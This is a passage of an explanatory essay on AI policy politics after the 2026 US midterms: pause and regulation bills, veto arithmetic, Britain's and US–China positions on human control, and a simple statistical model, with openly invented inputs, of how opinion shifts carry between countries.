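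Money didn't reliably help the safety side either. In a Democratic primary in New York in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters in the most expensive contest of the year had little chance to choose between safety rules and no rules. None of the groups in the table made a pause its central demand.

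Even if AI didn't cause the results, they may change how legislators behave. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's campaign groups less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Companies also influence policy by lobbying, which continues between elections, when few voters are watching. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that in one quarter of 2025 Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying and the chipmaker Nvidia spent $1.9 million, up from $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $1 million, a record for both. Not all of this lobbying is against regulation, since Anthropic wants some. But each company will try to shape the details of a bill, and a bill can keep a popular title while its requirements become weaker. Newton compares this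 with social media, which Congress argued about regulating for years after the 2016 election without passing anything meaningful, leaving the job largely to judges and juries.

### What the new Congress could pass

The proposals before Congress, or on their way to it, range from ordinary regulation to an outright ban:

| Proposal | What it would do | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Stop the building of data centres for a time | Moratorium on construction |
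| Bill planned by Sanders and Casar | Pause advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules, and permanently ban superintelligence | Pause and ban |
| Amodei's November outline | Require testing and outside evaluators, and limit the pace of the frontier | Regulation and slowdown |
| FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Set federal rules for frontier AI that override some state laws | Regulation |
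| The stronger bill that Hashim expects | Set tough safety standards, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models | Regulation, possibly with the power to stop a model |

Hashim predicts that some form of bill requiring AI companies to get approval for their models will pass in the first months of 2027, and thinks data-centre moratoria or strict liability for developers may also be considered. The bill would come closer to a pause if companies needed approval before training a model, because a regulator could then stop development one model at a time. If they needed approval only before release, they could keep training successors while they waited.

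A bill that a majority of Congress supports can still be blocked at several stages. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Hashim thought Democrats might win 56 seats at most. President Trump can then veto the bill, as Revell notes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with 56 senators and 261 representatives, the highest House total Hashim considered possible, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. They would need more if any Democrats defected, which is likely for a pause given how quickly two moderate Democrats attacked the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill.

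A bill that Trump is willing to sign therefore has a much better chance than one he opposes. Hashim, writing within hours of the results, guesses that Trump might sign a strong safety bill because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him on AI. In one sign of movement within his party, Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, argues in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that Republicans lost ground on AI safety and should write the president's own "AI accord" into law. But Trump rejected even a voluntary slowdown in September, and a law requiring a pause would go much further.

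Committees can investigate without the president's signature, so hearings will probably come before any law. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use subpoenas to examine exports of AI chips, the military's use of AI, defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and how companies test their models. Representative Greg Casar promised before the election to bring AI chief executives before Congress. Hearings can make an issue more prominent, but they can also let legislators show concern without voting for a restriction.

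In the United States, the administration endorsed neither a pause nor a slowdown. A few members of Congress endorsed one or the other, and many more candidates endorsed limits on data centres.

### Britain asks for human control

British opinion had already turned against AI when Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke about it on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction.

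Burnham's main proposal was a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, but not a pause or a slowdown. A rule against AI improving itself without human direction could restrain frontier development, but only if governments defined what counts as direction and checked that companies provided it. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

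A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), from the news site Business Quarter, reports that Burnham wants international principles first. Britain's limited leverage is a better explanation for this delay than veto points. A British law could bind Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but it couldn't stop companies in California or China from training the models that Burnham is worried about. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons faces fewer veto points than an American president and can usually pass a bill that the president could not.

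Waiting for other countries also lets a government agree with worried voters without burdening anyone at home. Burnham's speech is therefore evidence that public concern had reached the top of the British government, but much weaker evidence that the government would accept a restriction on its own companies.

### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Accounts of what they agreed don't match exactly. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives Trump's version and China's, and *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) gives Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's.

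| Whose account | What it claims | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | The two leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed | He gave no details |
| Chinese government | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | A principle, with no stated means of checking it |
| Bessent | The leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | It appears in no written statement released after the talks |

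After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported at the time. Neither arrangement limits what anyone may build, but they could become useful if the two countries ever tried to negotiate a pause, because each would need a way to voice its suspicions about the other.

Neither leader endorsed a pause or slowdown in any of these accounts. They came closest to agreeing on human control of AI, though Bessent is the only source for the military part. Amodei had listed a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses as the easiest agreement to reach with China. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the two governments have only begun to work toward one.

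In the AI Policy Institute's survey, most American voters wanted companies to demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans. This is stricter than the position of Trump, Xi and Burnham, who treated human control as a goal to pursue while development continues. Their position allows a government to agree with the public in principle without restricting its companies.

Rivalry makes the stricter version hard to adopt. A national pause has the same weakness as a town's ban on data centres, since the work can continue elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, has long treated this as a problem for governments to solve together. He called in Time magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with international agreements to stop the work from moving to another country. He titled an April 2026 essay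 *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

A worldwide moratorium would remove the fear of falling behind, but only if the countries that lead in AI joined it and could check that the others were complying. It would be harder to enact than any of the American bills, because Congress could pass a domestic pause over a president's veto but can't commit China to one.

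## How much one country's shift says about another's

Suppose support for a pause rises by 12 points in country A, and nobody has yet polled country B. The rise shows that such a shift is possible, but anyone who calls one likely in B should be able to say how likely. A simple model can estimate this. The inputs used here are invented, because no pollster seems to have repeated the same pause question across several countries, but the model shows which facts the estimate depends on.

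### A shared part and a national part

The model divides each country's shift into two parts. The shared part is the same everywhere, for example because people in every country hear about the same AI accident. The national part comes from a country's own parties, job market and scandals. Each part is as likely to be a fall as a rise, so x, the measured shift in A, means the shift beyond any trend that people already expected. Let m be the standard deviation of the shared part (roughly its typical size), t that of the national part, and s that of the polling error. The expected shift in B is

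x × m² / (m² + t² + s²)

The fraction is the proportion of the variation in measured shifts that comes from the shared part.

| | Modest national differences | Large national differences |
|---|---|---|
| Measured shift in A, x (invented) | 12 points | 12 points |
| Shared part, m (invented) | 5 points | 5 points |
| National part, t (invented) | 5 points | 10 points |
| Polling error, s (invented) | 2 points | 2 points |
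| Expected shift in B | 5.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 95% range for B | −7 to +18 | −19 to +24 |
| Chance that support rises at all in B | 82% | 58% |
| Chance that it rises by 12 points or more | 15% | 19% |
| The same chance before anyone polled A | 4% | 14% |

The ranges and chances assume that both parts and the error follow a normal distribution. In the left-hand column, the news from A more than triples the chance of an equally large rise in B, but such a rise is still unlikely. In the right-hand column, the news hardly changes that chance.

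The forecast for B stays wide because a poll in A contains no information about B's own parties, economy or scandals, and doesn't show how much of A's 12-point rise was shared. A bigger poll in A would barely help, since removing the polling error altogether would raise the estimate for B only from 5.6 to 6 points. Polling more countries would help more, and an average rise of 12 points across four countries would put the estimate at 9.3. But even someone who knew the shared part exactly would be unsure about B by roughly 10 points either way, because they still wouldn't know B's own national part.

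The model also assumes that every country reacts equally strongly to a shared event. If B usually reacts half as strongly as A, the estimate should be halved. It leaves out diffusion too, so any tendency of people in B to follow A, or to react against it, has to be added separately.

### What the two parts look like in real polls

Opinion on government spending gives a rough idea of realistic values. Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, used an international survey that asked people whether they favoured cuts in government spending. They scored each country from −100 (everyone strongly favours cuts) to +100 (everyone strongly opposes them). Four countries took part in all four rounds, and their scores changed as follows:

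| Country | 1985–90 | 1990–96 | 1996–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | +2.7 | +8.0 | +24.5 |
| Britain | −6.4 | −4.9 | +8.3 |
| Germany | +1.2 | −15.7 | +12.6 |
| United States | +2.1 | −4.9 | +22.4 |

All four countries turned against cuts in the last period, though by very different amounts. Between 1990 and 1996, Australia and Germany moved in opposite directions, perhaps because Germany was paying for reunification.

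Across the fifteen countries with scores for both 1996 and 2006, the average change was about +9 points, with a standard deviation of about 15. Scores fell in the Czech Republic, Japan and Poland. If we take 9 as the size of the shared part, and 15 as the national part and polling error combined, the fraction in the formula is about a quarter, so a 12-point shift in one country would imply a shift of about 3 points in another. This is only a rough guide, because one decade provides only one example of a shared shift.

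Public opinion on immigration has moved in opposite directions in different Western European countries. *Public responsiveness and the macro-origins of immigration opinions across Western Europe* (Van Hauwaert and Vegetti, 2025) combined nearly 2,500 survey results from 13 countries between 1980 and 2017. Opinion became less restrictive in Belgium, Denmark and Germany and more restrictive in Britain, Ireland and Italy. It tended to become more restrictive when unemployment rose and when opposition parties became more hostile to immigration, both of which are mostly national influences.

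Both examples cover years or decades, long enough for national influences to accumulate. In the weeks after a worldwide event, the part of a shift that countries share could be much larger relative to the national part, so a quick, simultaneous jump deserves more weight as evidence about other countries than a slow drift.

### The country that moved most

People tend to cite a country as an example because it shifted. They cite Germany rather than Britain on nuclear power after Fukushima, and Finland rather than Austria on NATO membership in 2022.

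Suppose a pollster surveys 30 countries and there is no shared shift, only national shifts with a standard deviation of 5 points and polling errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest measured shift would still be about 11 points on average, so a 12-point rise in the country that moved most is close to what we would expect without a shared shift. If we know only that A had the largest measured rise of the 30, the model's estimate of B's shift falls from 5.6 points to about 1.

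In the spending survey, Spain's score rose by 39 points between 1996 and 2006, more than any other country's, while the average rise in the other 14 was just under 7. Using every country in a survey, or choosing the comparison country before seeing the results, avoids selecting a country like Spain because its change was unusually large.

### Carrying a cause from one country to another

Campaigners often have a different question in mind. They want to know what would happen in B if the cause of A's shift, such as a leader's endorsement, also occurred there. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can carry the effect of a cause from one population to another. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same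 effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can take the effect in each age group in Los Angeles, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the results:

effect in B = sum over groups of (effect on the group in A × the group's share of B)

In the following invented example, a leader publicly endorses a slowdown:

| Group | Effect on support | Share of A | Share of B |
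|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of parties that back a slowdown | +10 points | 70% | 40% |
| Everyone else | −2 points | 30% | 60% |
| Net effect on the whole country | | +6.4 points | +2.8 points |

The endorsement's net effect on support is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 in A and 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 in B. The effect in B is less than half that in A, even though followers of each kind of party react the same way in both countries. The endorsement would reduce support in a country where the backing parties' followers made up less than about 17% of the population.

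Reweighting fails if the matched groups differ in other ways that affect their response. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers in Los Angeles recorded people's language skills instead of their age. If New Yorkers acquire those skills younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills will differ in age, and may respond differently to the treatment. Matching people by party support could fail in the same way. If people respond to the endorsement because they trust the leader, and party followers trust their leaders less in B than in A, the 10 points won't carry over to B.

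The cause may also change the sizes of the groups. For example, an endorsement of a slowdown by one party's leader could provoke a rival party to drop its support for one. If that cut the share of people in B who follow a party that backs a slowdown from 40% to 25%, and the effects within each group stayed the same, the net effect would fall from 2.8 points to 1 point. The effects should therefore be weighted by the groups' shares after the endorsement, which an earlier poll can't measure.

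All these figures describe people who hear about the endorsement. If only half of B's people hear about it, the national shift will be half as large. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that researchers can't tell from statistics alone which differences between two populations matter. They also need some knowledge of why people respond as they do. For a pause, that would require experiments that show a leader's endorsement to randomly chosen people and report the effect by group.

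### When voters follow foreigners

A vote in one country can change opinion in others. Malet (2022), in *Cross-National Social Influence*, studied France's 2005 referendum, in which voters rejected a proposed constitution for the European Union. Two surveys happened to be under way in other countries at the time, which let Malet estimate the effect of the result. Opposition to the constitution rose in those countries after the French vote. The shift included well-informed voters, which suggests that the result prompted people to think about the issue and not only to join the winning side.

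Malet proposes three conditions for this kind of influence: proximity, newsworthiness and scope. The French vote was an unusually favourable case because other Europeans had to decide on the same document. A vote in one country to pause AI would give foreigners a less direct precedent, unless their own government was considering a similar law.

Most earlier studies had found that foreign votes discourage imitation, but Britain's departure from the European Union seems to have both discouraged and encouraged it. poliscidata's *Does Brexit Spark Voter Contagion?* summarises a study that surveyed 58,959 people in the other 27 member states and 2,241 Swiss voters. People with a positive view of withdrawal were more likely to support it elsewhere, while bad experiences with withdrawal tended to discourage imitation. People also interpreted events to suit what they already believed. A pause that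 visibly reduced jobs or investment in one country could lower support for a pause in another.

The response also depends on which country acts first. For *What Do Voters Learn from Foreign News?*, Chiang, Kuo and colleagues showed news about a trade agreement between South Korea and China to randomly chosen participants in Japan and Taiwan. They argue that such news makes some people want the same policy and others reject it, depending on whether they see the foreign country as a peer. If so, news of a Chinese restriction on AI could turn more Americans against a similar restriction than it persuades to support one.

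Average support can hide opposite reactions to a shift abroad. *Anti-immigration party success abroad and voter polarization at home* (Bohmelt, Ezrow and Zur, 2024) found that the success of anti-immigration parties in one country affected how polarised citizens were in another, and tested this with Austrian data around Germany's 2017 election. If an American shift towards a pause pleased half the public in another country and alarmed the other half, a poll there might show no change in total support while the two sides moved apart.

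### Opinion may cross a border where policy does not

Foreign examples can influence governments through voters. *Diffusion through Democracy* (Linos 2011) reports experiments on family policy that support the argument that foreign models and recommendations from international organisations can change what voters want, which gives politicians an electoral reason to copy them.

Policies should spread easily between American states, which share a language, a constitution and much of their news. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, a state was most likely to adopt a policy if neighbouring states and states whose voters held similar views had already adopted it. Since then, the best predictor has been whether the same party governs both the state and the earlier adopters. Accounting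 for similarities in voters' preferences hardly weakened that result.

When Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, began in 1966, a state's politics didn't predict how soon it would join. After the Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered to expand the programme, the states that accepted were mostly Democratic, although the federal government covered nearly all the cost and a larger share of people in Republican states would have benefited. DellaVigna and Kim don't claim to have proved what causes the patterns they describe. Still, if party control can keep a heavily subsidised policy from spreading between states, it could easily keep a costly one from spreading between countries, even where the public in both countries wants the same thing.

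Governments can copy one another's policies rapidly during an emergency. Shipan and Volden report in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* that by 2 April 2020, 38 US states had copied the first stay-at-home orders. Governors could issue those orders quickly, whereas a pause on AI would probably need a law or an international agreement.

Political institutions also affect how much a change in opinion is worth. Wlezien and Soroka compared each country's score on spending cuts with the growth in government spending the following year. They used one measure of how far the executive dominates the legislature and another of how many parties effectively share the seats in parliament, which tends to be higher under proportional representation. Their results imply the following response to a 10-point rise in a country's score:

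| System | Extra growth in government spending |
|---|---|
| Few parties and a weak executive, as in the United States | 1.4 percentage points |
| Few parties and a dominant executive, as in Britain | 0.5 |
| Many parties and a weak executive, as in Italy and Israel | 0.2, too small to distinguish from zero |

The same shift in opinion could change policy about three times as much in one democracy as in another. That figure comes from only 28 observations in 13 countries, so the ranking of countries is more reliable than the sizes of the differences between them. The ranking agrees with the same researchers' earlier work, including Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), in which American policy followed opinion more closely than British or Canadian policy did.

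The United States is not necessarily the country most likely to turn support for a pause into law. Congress can make small changes to the budget every year, but a pause would need a new law, which a president could veto. Wlezien and Soroka also note that policy follows opinion on issues the public considers important but not on others, and few American voters yet treat AI as important. All of this research concerns democracies, so it can't be used to predict how the Chinese government would respond to its own public.

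Once A has acted, its polls become harder to use as evidence about B. If people behave like a thermostat, a new restriction in A will reduce the share who want the government to do more. Someone who saw that fall might wrongly lower their estimate of support in B, which has no restriction. Wlezien and Soroka found this reaction to policy in countries with centralised public finances but hardly at all in highly federal ones, where people find it harder to tell which government is doing what. They suspect that their figures exaggerate the contrast.

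### Facts that should change the estimate

The following facts about A and B should raise or lower an estimate of how far a shift will carry:

| Fact | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of A's shift | An event that people in B also experienced or heard about | A domestic scandal, election or job market | Opinion |
| Past record | A and B reacted alike to earlier technological dangers | They reacted differently | Opinion |
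| Choice of A | Someone chose A before seeing its result | People cite A because it moved most | Opinion |
| Parties in B | Parties with many followers back a restriction | The largest parties oppose one | Opinion and policy |
| B's view of A | People see A as a peer whose decision turned out well | They see A as a rival, or its decision as a failure | Opinion and policy |
| Place in the AI race | B has few frontier companies, or A has as much to lose as B | B has leading companies and A has none | Opinion and policy |
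| Importance to voters | Many people in B vote on the issue | Few do | Policy |
| Legal powers | B's government can act under existing law | It needs a new law that opponents can block | Policy |

Rich countries are exposed to many of the same events, which probably makes a shift in one more likely to appear in others. Jungherr and colleagues note that European countries encounter AI partly through technologies, platforms and debates that begin elsewhere. Competition between countries over AI makes a shared shift less likely. Lundgren and Tallberg link less favourable attitudes to international rules in China and the United States to the two countries' competitive positions, a pattern that other researchers have found in trade and environmental politics.

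A shift in a country where it was unlikely is stronger evidence about other countries than the same shift where it was likely. Suppose an investment boom would normally have lowered support for a pause in A by 4 points (again, an invented number), but support rose by 12. The rise is then 16 points more than expected, and with the inputs from the left-hand column of the first table, the estimate for B grows from 5.6 points to 7.4. If A's politics would have raised support by 4 points anyway, the rise is only 8 points more than expected and the estimate shrinks to 3.7. The estimate must then be adjusted for any effect of B's own politics, in either direction. A 12-point rise in the United States, where the leading companies are based, would therefore be better evidence about Germany than a 12-point rise in Germany would be about the United States.
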